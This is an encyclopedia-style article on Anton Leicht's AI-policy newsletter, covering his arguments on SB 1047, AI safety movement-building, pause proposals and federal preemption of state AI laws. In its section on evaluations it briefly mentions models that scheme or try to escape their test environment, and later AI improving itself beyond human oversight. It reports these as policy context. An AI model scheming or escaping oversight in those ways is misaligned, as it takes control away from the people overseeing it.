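# Threading the Needle: Anton Leicht's newsletter on the politics of AI

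## Who writes Threading the Needle and what it covers

*Threading the Needle* is Anton Leicht's newsletter on the politics of artificial intelligence. It has run on Substack since January 2025 and is free to read. Leicht is a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and earlier worked in German and EU politics. He writes about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Most essays discuss which rules for frontier AI could pass a legislature and survive a change of government, how the people most worried about the technology should act in politics, and what countries without a leading AI company can still do. He writes little about how the models work.

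### From the Bundestag to Carnegie

Leicht trained as a philosopher and then worked in politics. According to an older CV on his website, he was a policy adviser in the Bundestag, the German parliament, working mostly on economic and energy policy, and did political analysis and lobbying in Berlin and Brussels for the firm Berlin Global Advisors. In his master's thesis at the London School of Economics, he proposed a democratic way of handling normative uncertainty, the problem of how to act when nobody knows which moral view is right. In his doctoral research at Bayreuth University, under the philosopher Johanna Thoma, he took up a similar question about AI: who should have a voice in governing it, how to combine those voices into common goals, and how to turn those goals into effective policy. The newsletter is mostly about turning goals into policy.

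Alongside the doctorate, he was a policy specialist at KIRA, the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, where he did strategy, research and political outreach on AI policy in Germany and the EU. Many of his essays criticise AI safety advocates, who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI (he often calls their outlook "safetyist"), but his own work at KIRA was close to theirs. He disagrees with them about timing and tactics, but in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, he wrote that plenty of strong evidence suggests the risks are real.

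His current title is slightly unclear. In May 2026 he was a visiting scholar in the Carnegie Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program and had submitted his dissertation, on democratic oversight of AI agents, according to the Carnegie profile *Anton Leicht*. Two interviewers introduced him as a fellow later in 2026: Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and geopolitics. His post may have changed over the summer, or the hosts may have used "fellow" loosely.

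### The events the essays assume

Leicht writes for people who followed AI policy from 2023 onward, and the early essays explain little of it.

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain used the occasion to launch an AI Safety Institute, a government body whose technical staff test new models, and the US announced its own the same week. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed an international network.

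The fight over SB 1047 came next. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to remain able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers if they failed to do this and catastrophe followed. Several large AI companies, investors, open-source developers and some academics opposed the bill, while AI safety groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

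The EU meanwhile passed a much larger law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It mainly sorts uses of AI by risk, but it also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. These duties were nearly dropped in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy pushed to leave such models to self-regulation. In July 2025, after months of drafting with companies and outside experts, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to do so.

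By then the mood among governments had changed. France hosted the next big summit in Paris in February 2025, named it the AI Action Summit, and focused it on investment and adoption. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and neither the US nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Six days after the summit ended, Leicht published *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, in which he called the safety advocates' 2023 playbook obsolete.

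### The argument before the newsletter

He had reached much of that view the previous autumn. On 1 October 2024, days after Newsom's decision, he published *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* on his own website. He worried that governments elsewhere would assume the bill was bad because the state with the most AI expertise and a reputation for regulating had rejected it. He thought supporters had made this worse by insisting that SB 1047 asked for very little, since the failure of a minimal bill seems to discredit the whole idea. The veto also raised doubts about enforcement, because most of the relevant companies are in California and a foreign regulator who wants to stop a dangerous training run may need Californian officials to help. And the fight had created an organised opposition. Before it, advocates could present safety rules to conservatives and business-friendly parties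 as common sense that few people objected to. Now they had, in his words, "all the harms of a polarised debate and still no law".

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, from 3 December 2024, widens this into a judgement on two years of work by safety groups. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians who had never thought about advanced AI were suddenly willing to listen, and these groups tried to use the opening to get binding rules passed. Leicht found little in the results that looked secure. SB 1047 had failed. President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and so was the US safety institute. The EU had its AI Act, but passing it had used up a lot of goodwill, and the French government had made obstructing safety efforts a priority. Only Britain seemed to be keeping its commitments, with the new Labour government mostly upholding those of its Conservative predecessor.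 Leicht doubted that the campaign had made comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028 much more likely.

The first of his two explanations is that advocates were asking for rules on technology that did not exist yet. To justify strict measures, they had to describe frightening scenarios, and the caveats they usually included got lost in short meetings and press coverage. His example is biological weapons. Some officials came to believe that AI help with making pathogens was an urgent danger. When later evidence pointed to limited current risk, the advocates who had relied on the subject lost credibility. Rules against future harms also impose immediate burdens, such as paperwork for companies, while nobody's life gets visibly better in the near term.

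The second explanation is about allies and enemies. To save the AI Act at the last minute, safety advocates allied with a broad civil society coalition that industry and right-wing parties disliked, and they inherited some of that dislike. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 let critics say that the bill's backers just wanted to slow AI down for their own reasons. Whenever safety proposals matched what leading developers wanted, opponents called it regulatory capture (companies writing the rules that bind them). California opponents mostly held firm even after the bill's authors made real concessions, and Leicht expected them to regroup faster the next time.

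He would have used the window to build institutions instead. The safety institutes had gathered expertise and won respect across political lines, and founding them provoked far less resistance than regulation did. If the dangers later became concrete, a recommendation from an established government body would carry weight that an advocacy group's would not.

Leicht's argument depends on his stated assumption that AI risks grow fairly smoothly, with visible medium-sized harms before any catastrophic ones. Someone who expects capabilities to jump suddenly, without warning, should not save political capital for a later opportunity that may never come. Leicht grants that on this view the advocates should, if anything, have pushed harder. So much of his disagreement with the people he criticises is about how AI will develop, which political experience cannot settle.

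His evidence is also one observer's reading of events, with no comparison case, though it is hard to see what one would look like. Later events partly fit his reading. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The British and American institutes both survived, which supports the case for institutions, although both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names within six months. But in September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower law built on transparency. That seems to count against the idea that the SB 1047 fight had made further legislation harder to pass, though Leicht's standard was comprehensive legislation, and SB 53 falls well short of it.

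Ten days after the Tech Policy Press essay came a companion on evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Evaluations look like the least controversial tool in AI policy. In *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* Leicht explained why he thought their political support was fragile:

- The same funders often pay both for the organisations that run evaluations and for the groups that lobby governments to require them. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, had been involved in drafting SB 1047 and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He resolved the conflict, but in Leicht's view it had already cost the bill support.
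- Alarming results about capabilities attract headlines and also flatter the developer, since a model that can scheme sounds impressive. Findings about how often a model actually misbehaves get much less attention.
- Many results look like the drawing that is a rabbit to one viewer and a duck to another. If a model tries to escape its test environment after a researcher prompted it to pursue a goal at all costs, worried readers see the escape and sceptics see the prompt.
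- Developers kept releasing models whatever the evaluations found, and no jurisdiction at the time required a model to pass any before release. Each alarming report without consequences teaches officials to ignore the next one.

He wanted evaluators, or some neutral body, to attach an explicit recommendation to evaluation results, from "don't release this at all" to unrestricted release, and to say whether a finding concerned the current model or only the direction of progress. Outsiders could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. As is typical of his work, he declines to judge the technical merits of evaluations and asks only who funds them, who gains from a scary result, and how their credibility changes over time.

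### The newsletter, 2025 to 2026

The *Threading the Needle* archive starts in June 2024 with notes on *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series forecasting very fast AI progress. That post, the one on the SB 1047 veto and another from 9 January 2025 are labelled as archived and not optimised for Substack. The regular run begins with *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* on 23 January 2025, which is a sensible date to treat as the newsletter's start.

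Carnegie's profile describes the newsletter as weekly, which was about right for most of 2025. Leicht published eleven posts in the eleven weeks to 7 April 2025, and Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, counted 55 issues by March 2026. In 2026 the pace dropped to about one post a fortnight. The archive shows twelve posts in the 24 weeks between 17 December 2025 and 4 June 2026.

Leicht sorts the posts into three categories, though he often files one under two or all three. *Politics & AI Policy* is mainly about the United States. It includes a run of posts on AI and jobs from the summer of 2025, and several on party politics and on preemption, federal law that would block the states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. *Political Strategy* covers what he thinks advocates are doing wrong, in posts such as *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* from September 2025. The third category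 was called *AI & Geopolitics* in mid-2025, but by February 2026 he had renamed it *Geopolitics & Middle Powers*. Middle powers are countries other than the US and China with real economic or technical weight but no leading frontier AI company, such as Germany, Japan or Canada. The new name reflected a shift in his attention. Seven of those twelve posts from December to June deal with allies, summits or access to American models, including *Cut Off*, from 13 May, which warned that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective.

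A month later, the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic's leading model. Leicht responded within days with *The Moonshot* (2026), a plan for a group of democracies to build their own frontier AI developer for about $500 billion over four years. He presented it both as a real plan and as a demonstration of why it would probably fail. On 15 September, he and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), which addressed the latest dispute, over AI company leaders' calls to slow development.

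### Readers, co-authors and critics

Groups that distrust one another listen to Leicht. At 80,000 Hours, which has long steered people towards careers in reducing AI risk, Reed introduced him as a writer whose ideas "somehow sound both secret and obvious". The magazine Asterisk published *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, his essay on how countries without frontier AI could end up with its risks and few of its benefits. In autumn 2025 he attended The Curve, a conference in Berkeley that brings safety advocates together with accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Many of the guests had fought each other over SB 1047. In *A Coalition For The Future*, a guest essay he wrote afterwards, he urged each camp to stop treating the other's defeat as a goal in itself.

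Leicht's most frequent co-author, Dean W. Ball, comes from the side that opposed SB 1047. Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, criticised the bill in 2024 and a year later worked in the Trump White House, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. In March 2025 Leicht posted a critique of Ball's proposal for private AI governance, but by February 2026 they were writing together. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a Carnegie paper, argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies. In June they published *Betting on Humans*, a newsletter post on AI and jobs. Ball is now hard to place in either camp. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he signed the September 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and that the slowdown he has in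 mind is temporary.

Safety advocates respond to Leicht on their own forums and in their own publications, and they don't always disagree with him. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, based part of its plan for middle powers on his warning about access to frontier models, and called the post containing that warning "great". In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praised Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* as the best thing written on sovereign AI, but complained that a writer who shows so convincingly how much an ambitious policy would demand can leave readers with a case for doing nothing. That complaint also applies to some of Leicht's other work.

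## Should AI safety advocates build a mass movement or call for a pause?

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates should neither build a mass movement nor call for a pause. He reached this position over three essays between February 2025 and March 2026. The first mostly explains why safety advocates had stopped winning.

### Why expert briefings stopped working

The playbook that Leicht called obsolete in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* depended on politicians who knew, in 2023, that they needed AI explained to them. The people best able to explain it were often worried about catastrophic risks, so they also gave warnings and policy suggestions. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, whose repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the first AI Safety Institute.

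By early 2025, politicians had learned something about AI and thought they knew much more than they did, so they felt less need for neutral experts. The experts also no longer looked neutral. An aide could find out in one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047, and Republicans associated safety rules with the Biden administration.

Advocates therefore needed another way to make politicians care, and Leicht thought they had none. Voters approve of safety rules when asked, but they rank the issue low when they say what matters most to them. Opponents of regulation can tie their position to growth or American supremacy, which voters rank much higher. Safety also lacked a party to champion it. Republicans linked it to the Democrats closely enough to punish it, yet few Democrats campaigned on it or objected when Vance disowned it in Paris. The remaining option was "Secret Congress",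 a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that happens out of public view. It only works for policies with small downsides, because large ones give either party a reason to start a public fight. Safety rules looked likely to be expensive, to set the US back in the race with China and to cause friction with a deregulating administration.

A shocking accident might change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but Leicht didn't want to count on one. AI could go well until it goes very badly, so the first accident large enough to move politicians might also be a catastrophe.

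The same events may have a less structural explanation. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone describes official interest as rising and falling, and lists changes of government and competing priorities among the possible reasons. If she is right, advocates in 2025 were partly unlucky, and ministers might listen again even if advocates keep the same strategy.

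Leicht warned against renaming the field "AI security" and bringing Republicans the old proposals. He expected officials to recognise them, and wanted advocates to decide which of their 2023 demands they would give up before they looked for a new name. *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply on LessWrong, gave more weight to presentation and argued that the field should reframe its message because one about how not to be killed is unattractive. A commenter replied that not being killed was still the point.

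The other temptation was what he called poisoned wins: strict enforcement of whatever safety agreements remained, support for broad state AI bills or another SB 1047-style fight in California, and alliances with groups resisting automation or data centres. He doubted that a law in Texas would have much effect on how advanced AI turned out, but he thought opponents would blame safety advocates for every unpopular clause, and the advocates' next change of course would be harder to believe. A week later, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* recommended a more varied set of organisations and ideas, which could take more risks and would be less vulnerable.

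### The case against a movement

Some advocates instead concluded from the same losses that politicians felt no pressure from voters and that advocates should create some. By September 2025 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, had made national headlines in Britain with a protest campaign against Google DeepMind. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had started steering people into movement-building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that all this would probably do more harm than good.

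Leicht first argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, judge it by its progress on those demands, and feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety would have to keep changing its demands because nobody yet knows which rules will prove useful, a point that also underlies his *A Moving Target*, from July 2025. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 training operations, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. The Brexit campaign did very well by uniting people with different grievances behind one demand, but their support didn't transfer to anything else after the referendum. The proposals that safety groups were making in 2025, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too modest to draw anyone to a protest.

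A movement can survive new demands if its members can see the underlying problem getting better. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. There is no similar way to measure reductions in extinction risk, and some apparent victories could make things worse. For example, if public pressure leads a company to withhold its strongest model, the company may keep using it internally.

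Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who would join are worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or big tech, and their demands are easier to explain. Politicians could then satisfy them with AI regulation that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

He also thinks a movement would damage the influence AI safety advocates already have. When the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, objections from the populist right carried weight because senators took them for genuine grassroots anger. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the national mood they seem to reflect. If it turns out that safety funders recruited them, they are weak evidence of that mood, and opponents can dismiss real anger as manufactured too. A movement would also hurt expert organisations. Most of the public knows nothing about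 AI safety, so a badly judged protest could form their first impression of it, and shared donors would make it hard for the experts to deny a connection.

Leicht would rather have narrow groups, each with its own constituency. He points to Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers or for artists worried about copyright. This may not avoid his own objection. A group that speaks for artists but is funded by safety donors is easier to accuse of astroturfing (faking grassroots support) than a movement that is open about its purpose. He says the groups must credibly represent their members, but he also sees an advantage in outsiders not identifying them as mainly about safety.

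Much of Leicht's argument rests on analogy, and people who disagree can point to a gap in it. He says himself that expert advocacy lacked leverage, and it is hard to see what besides a broader movement could supply much of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes roughly this case, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that even the cleverest law that could pass under present constraints would do almost nothing to stop AI, so advocates should work on changing those constraints until a pause becomes politically plausible. It is also unclear whether the groups in a broad movement could agree on anything. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes how little connects striking Hollywood writers, a town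 fighting a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity, and cites Leicht among the sceptics.

### The data centre bill and the case against a pause

In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. It would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections for workers, the environment and humanity's survival. In this debate, a pause means a legally imposed halt to frontier AI development or to the data centre construction it needs, so the bill would impose one. Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* on 31 March that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the bill.

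He thinks frontier AI has developed under lucky conditions that a pause would put at risk:

- Researchers have made each breakthrough about as early as the available compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) allowed. That leaves little "compute overhang", meaning spare hardware that would let a new idea produce a sudden jump, and progress has to wait for construction that governments can see.
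- Several private companies lead, so they must compete for staff and customers, and neither a government nor a monopolist controls the technology.
- Democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their citizens some legislative power over it.

An interruption could end any of this. Investors who lose their money may not return, and governments that overlooked AI while companies in San Francisco were building it will not overlook it again.

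Leicht gave the bill little chance. It drew support from what he calls a horseshoe, the populist left joined to the populist right. Republican Senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. Ideas with such backing, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely got far in the Senate, where most bills need sixty votes. The same alliance had helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws, but blocking something is easier than agreeing on what to enact. Leicht expected moderate senators to condemn the bill as an easy way to show that their own AI proposals aren't hostile to technology.

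Leicht is more worried that some version of a pause might pass. Only a very broad anti-AI alliance could pass one, and the people afraid of extinction would be among its weakest members, so they would lose the details they care about, such as limits on what companies develop internally. Its politicians would want an achievement before the presidential primaries. They could pass a domestic moratorium by then but not secure an international treaty, which Leicht considers immensely difficult in any case. He expects them to settle for the moratorium and promise to deal with the rest of the world later.

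Leicht considers a US-only pause the worst outcome for safety. He expects that chips, money and researchers would move to a country that declined to join, and development would resume there, perhaps outside any democracy and among people who had learned to avoid attention. He doesn't think the bill's export controls solve this, because supply chains move over time and developers can gather existing chips elsewhere.

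Advocates often reply that a pause bill can be useful without passing. This argument relies on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing makes its moderates look reasonable, though it can also discredit them. Leicht had granted in September that research on activism supports the helpful effect, provided the public can tell the two wings apart, but he sees no moderates who stand to gain in this case. Within hours, Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were dismissing the whole idea with phrases like "idiocy" and "China First" rather than offering a gentler pause. He also thinks dilution is more dangerous here than in climate policy, where almost any law that cuts emissions helps. A partial pause could be worse than none, and a moderate who borrowed from the radicals would probably take their argument about jobs and leave out extinction.

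He proposes a three-step plan instead. First, states, Congress and international bodies would require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, while governments build the capacity to use what they learn. Independent auditors, under tight oversight, would then hold companies to their promises. Last, legislators would write narrow rules for whatever problems the audits showed the market wasn't fixing. In March he thought the transparency work was going well and the auditing was just getting started. He deliberately leaves the final rules open because he doesn't believe anyone knows enough yet to write them.

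### Krueger's objections and Leicht's answer

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, published a point-by-point reply in April, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. He also founded Evitable, which Common Dreams describes as a nonprofit that educates the public about AI's risks. In *My last 7 blog posts*, he called the reasoning in both of Leicht's essays sloppy.

Krueger says a pause is meant to give people time to improve the situation, and that Leicht wrongly treats it as exchanging the present situation for another drawn at random. He also disputes that the present situation is good. He argues that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, that the US government wants speed, and that competition makes AI companies hurry. He thinks compute overhang matters little compared with the acceleration he expects once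 AI does AI research without humans. He also thinks the race probably ends in extinction whether or not democracies lead it.

He accuses Leicht of assuming that the political mood will stay roughly the same, although research by Blue Rose showed AI gaining salience faster than any other issue. He expects national security officials to fight a US-only pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one instead. He thinks that if people worried about extinction had real influence, the compromise would more likely be compute controls built into the hardware. Some of those people would accept a data centre ban for the delay alone.

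Krueger also asks what happens under the three-step plan if the auditors find a system too dangerous to build. Someone may by then conclude that only a global pause would be enough, and Leicht offers no way to achieve one. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) makes a related argument against waiting. He thinks international coordination, which already looks hard, will be harder once AI reaches human level.

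Leicht conceded in the comments that he hadn't developed the idea of a pause as a redraw, and then explained how it would work. Existing data centres might keep running, but the companies and investors behind them probably wouldn't survive in their present form if construction stopped. Everyone would still know that advanced AI is possible, and some would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to escape a pause movement's notice. He found Krueger's prediction about security officials too convenient, because it requires them to be strong enough to delay a pause for months or years of negotiation but unable or unwilling to kill it. A president would also feel much the same pressure as the sixty senators who had just voted for the pause.

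Leicht's claim that a construction ban could well wreck the investment boom is more persuasive than his claim that a pause wouldn't buy time. He insists that frontier AI depends on the most complex supply chain in history. A secret replacement that manages without it might take a long time to arrive, which is what pause advocates want. Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous the current path is. Someone who expects it to end in extinction should accept a different path even on fairly bad terms. Leicht says he is arguing from that person's premises, but his case for protecting the current path relies on it going well.

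They are closer on the movement itself, since both think an anti-AI movement will exist whatever safety advocates do. Krueger wants advocates to join and steer it. Leicht thinks attaching their cause to it could damage their reputation without giving them enough influence to secure something as demanding as a treaty. Some evidence supports Krueger. The bill's export clause names existential risk, and he has sat on a panel with Sanders. An attendee's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, describes PauseAI training its members to lobby and advocating a treaty, the demand Leicht expects to be dropped. Still, a bill drafted by sympathetic politicians is weak evidence of what would remain after sixty senators had negotiated over it.

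They also disagree about how quickly politics can change. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advises anyone who wants AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the 2026 midterms and finish before the primaries. This argument for moving fast is awkward for him, because he thinks the same deadline would produce a rushed, US-only pause.

### Pause advocacy by late 2026

The data centre bill has not become law, but hostility to data centres spread well beyond the horseshoe. In *The year tech started losing*, published by the news site Semafor in August, Weigel (2026) reported that the backlash had made AI sceptics of both Democrats and Republicans. Leicht had also shifted a little by then. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview that summer, he said that a broad populist base could support making data centres harder to build, and that some moderates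 would be interested. In March he had expected moderates to compete in condemning the idea.

He still rejected an indefinite pause, because he thought no politician would crash the stock market on purpose. But he told ChinaTalk that there could be a good version of a "marginal, coordinated slowdown", in which companies move some compute from training new models to running existing ones. He also doubted the broad alliance because, if unemployment reached 10 percent, voters would want AI out of workplaces, and a ban on deployment would satisfy them. Companies could obey the ban and keep building stronger models internally. This objection holds even if the politics moves as fast as Krueger hopes, since voters would be angry about deployment rather than development.

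Meanwhile, the companies were becoming more open to a slowdown. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in June Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. The letter on pacing AI development that Dean Ball signed followed in September. Leicht's claim that the radical flank had no moderate counterpart was therefore out of date within six months, though this doesn't show that the protesters created that counterpart. Anthropic's stated concern was AI that improves itself beyond human oversight, and it might have made the proposal even if no one had demonstrated outside its office.

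Then, in September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk had surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun admitting such fears to one another and that Coxon prompted many more to do so. The same post mentions a new measure from Sanders, this time with Representative Casar.

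Only weeks earlier, Leicht had told ChinaTalk that he doubted catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because few warning signs would be both frightening and survivable. The autumn's events count against that forecast, though the surge of attention has not yet produced a bloc of voters. They fit his views on tactics better, because the person who set off the surge was an insider whom no movement had to recruit, and he had the expert credibility that Leicht had wanted safety advocates to protect.

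Leicht's own advice has changed over time. His February 2025 warning about labour alliances is compatible with his later praise for narrow labour and copyright groups, since he wanted those groups to keep their own names and stay separate from the safety brand. His positions on state laws are harder to reconcile. In February he listed support for state bills among the poisoned wins; thirteen months later, state transparency rules were part of the first step of his plan, and he was pleased with their progress. He may have objected to sprawling bills and come to like modest ones, but he had also argued that state legislation could hardly affect what mattered, and *Press Play To Continue* doesn't explain why that changed.

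His advice to donors also changed. In September 2025 he urged safety funders to distance themselves very clearly from movement-building. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay about the fortunes AI company employees were about to make, he complained that the main safety groups had tied themselves to one sprawling alliance whose other members would never accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. He wanted donors to fund many separate organisations with different politics, much as he had in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, and he told those who believed in a pause to fund groups that call for one. He reasoned that opponents can easily attack a small cluster of like-minded groups but would struggle to attack a field whose members disagree in public.

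## Preemption, party politics and jobs in the United States

Leicht's advice to safety advocates depends on his view that ordinary political conflict over the economy, party coalitions and cultural grievances will decide American AI policy more than anyone's arguments about AI.

### Why AI policy follows ordinary politics

Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* came out on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration, when the AI industry seemed to have won Washington over. He compared the industry's position to that of nuclear power in the mid-1950s, when engineers had working reactors and little reason to expect that accidents and politics would limit nuclear power to a small share of the world's energy. By 2025, tech executives had allied with one party, so the other would have a reason to punish them when it returned to power.

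He also expected trouble from "AI longshoremen", workers with enough political power to stop their own replacement. The dockworkers' union had recently blocked port automation in the US, although the economic case for it was strong and rival countries had automated their ports. The office workers AI threatens are richer and far more numerous than dockworkers.

By April 2026 many advocates were trying to raise AI's salience, meaning how much voters care about it compared with other issues, on the assumption that politicians would then look for good AI policy. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that rising salience makes policy worse. AI's effects are diffuse and hard to trace, so once voters worry about AI and jobs, they will blame it for unemployment from any cause but are less likely to credit it for slightly faster growth. Politicians will attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning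 on, as Sanders did with corporate power and Hawley with big tech. How strict the rules become then depends on whether AI is a convenient way to talk about those grievances and on how aggrieved voters feel that year, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous the models are.

Leicht thinks the right tactics depend on how much precision a policy needs. Large-scale redistribution after job losses can't pass without public pressure, and even a crude version might help, so people who want it should have proposals ready. A crude frontier safety law or treaty could do harm, so he wants industry and safety groups to keep those subjects out of campaigns, partly by using their political spending to steer politicians toward other issues. He admits that this delays the public's say and that it troubles him. He argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters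 judge the result. But voters will find it hard to judge a record on an issue that rich groups have paid to keep out of campaigns.

His central claim is also difficult to test. He wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that AI's low rank in issue polls proves little, because people who care about it will report worrying about jobs, inequality or tech oligarchs. That is plausible, but it makes almost any poll compatible with his claim. A more direct test, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gives him partial support. It presented people in several countries with competing political narratives about AI and automation, and used online petitions to measure whether they would act. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences as expected. But they also made people less likely to mobilise and reduced support for the extreme petitions, whereas Leicht expects politicisation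 to help populists. This is only modest evidence against him, because an experiment leaves out the parties and paid organisers who do most of the mobilising in a real campaign.

### The fight over state AI laws

The longest-running example is the attempt to preempt state AI laws at the federal level. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into Trump's budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how it failed. Hawley and two other Republican senators, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, rebelled. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large populist audience, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates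 the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost.

Leicht gives the populist right much of the credit for stopping the moratorium, but in *Seductive Salience* he describes a wider coalition that ranged from artists in Nashville to people on Bannon's show who fear extinction. Its members only had to share a dislike of Cruz or the moratorium. He thinks salience is mainly useful for stopping bills.

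Republicans were divided. In May 2025, Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* had named three questions the right needed to settle: what winning an AI race means, how much jobs matter, and whom to trust. A December 2024 quarrel over visas for skilled workers had already exposed the division over jobs. His *AI Policy & Labor Politics* calls that quarrel a test run. Populists were willing to give up some growth to protect American workers, but the tech executives allied with Trump were not, and the executives mostly won that time. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* now describes three camps, including the Skeptics, who are religious, populist and worried about workers, children and the power of big tech.

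In the autumn of 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, with Trump's endorsement, tried to add a version of the moratorium to the annual defence bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, the leaders of both parties who were drafting the bill didn't support the idea, and prominent Republican governors opposed it. Trump then bypassed Congress and signed an executive order on 11 December. According to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed two White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis objected.

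An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray judged that the task force's likely legal theories face significant obstacles. One of these theories relies on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded in a commentary that the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety would probably survive such a challenge.

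In January 2026, Leicht predicted deadlock over preemption until the midterms. He reasoned that congressional Democrats could expect to be offered the same deal in the next Congress, on better terms and with more of the credit, and could campaign against tech companies in the meantime. He thought supporters of preemption had the best chance if they attached it to a child safety bill, since few politicians want to vote against one in an election year. But he doubted that supporters would offer Democrats enough to make a refusal look unreasonable.

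Both parts of this have held up well. The White House published a framework in March 2026 that, as CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes it, combined preemption with targeted measures to protect children. The states carried on regardless:

- **California:** SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
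- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois:** The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

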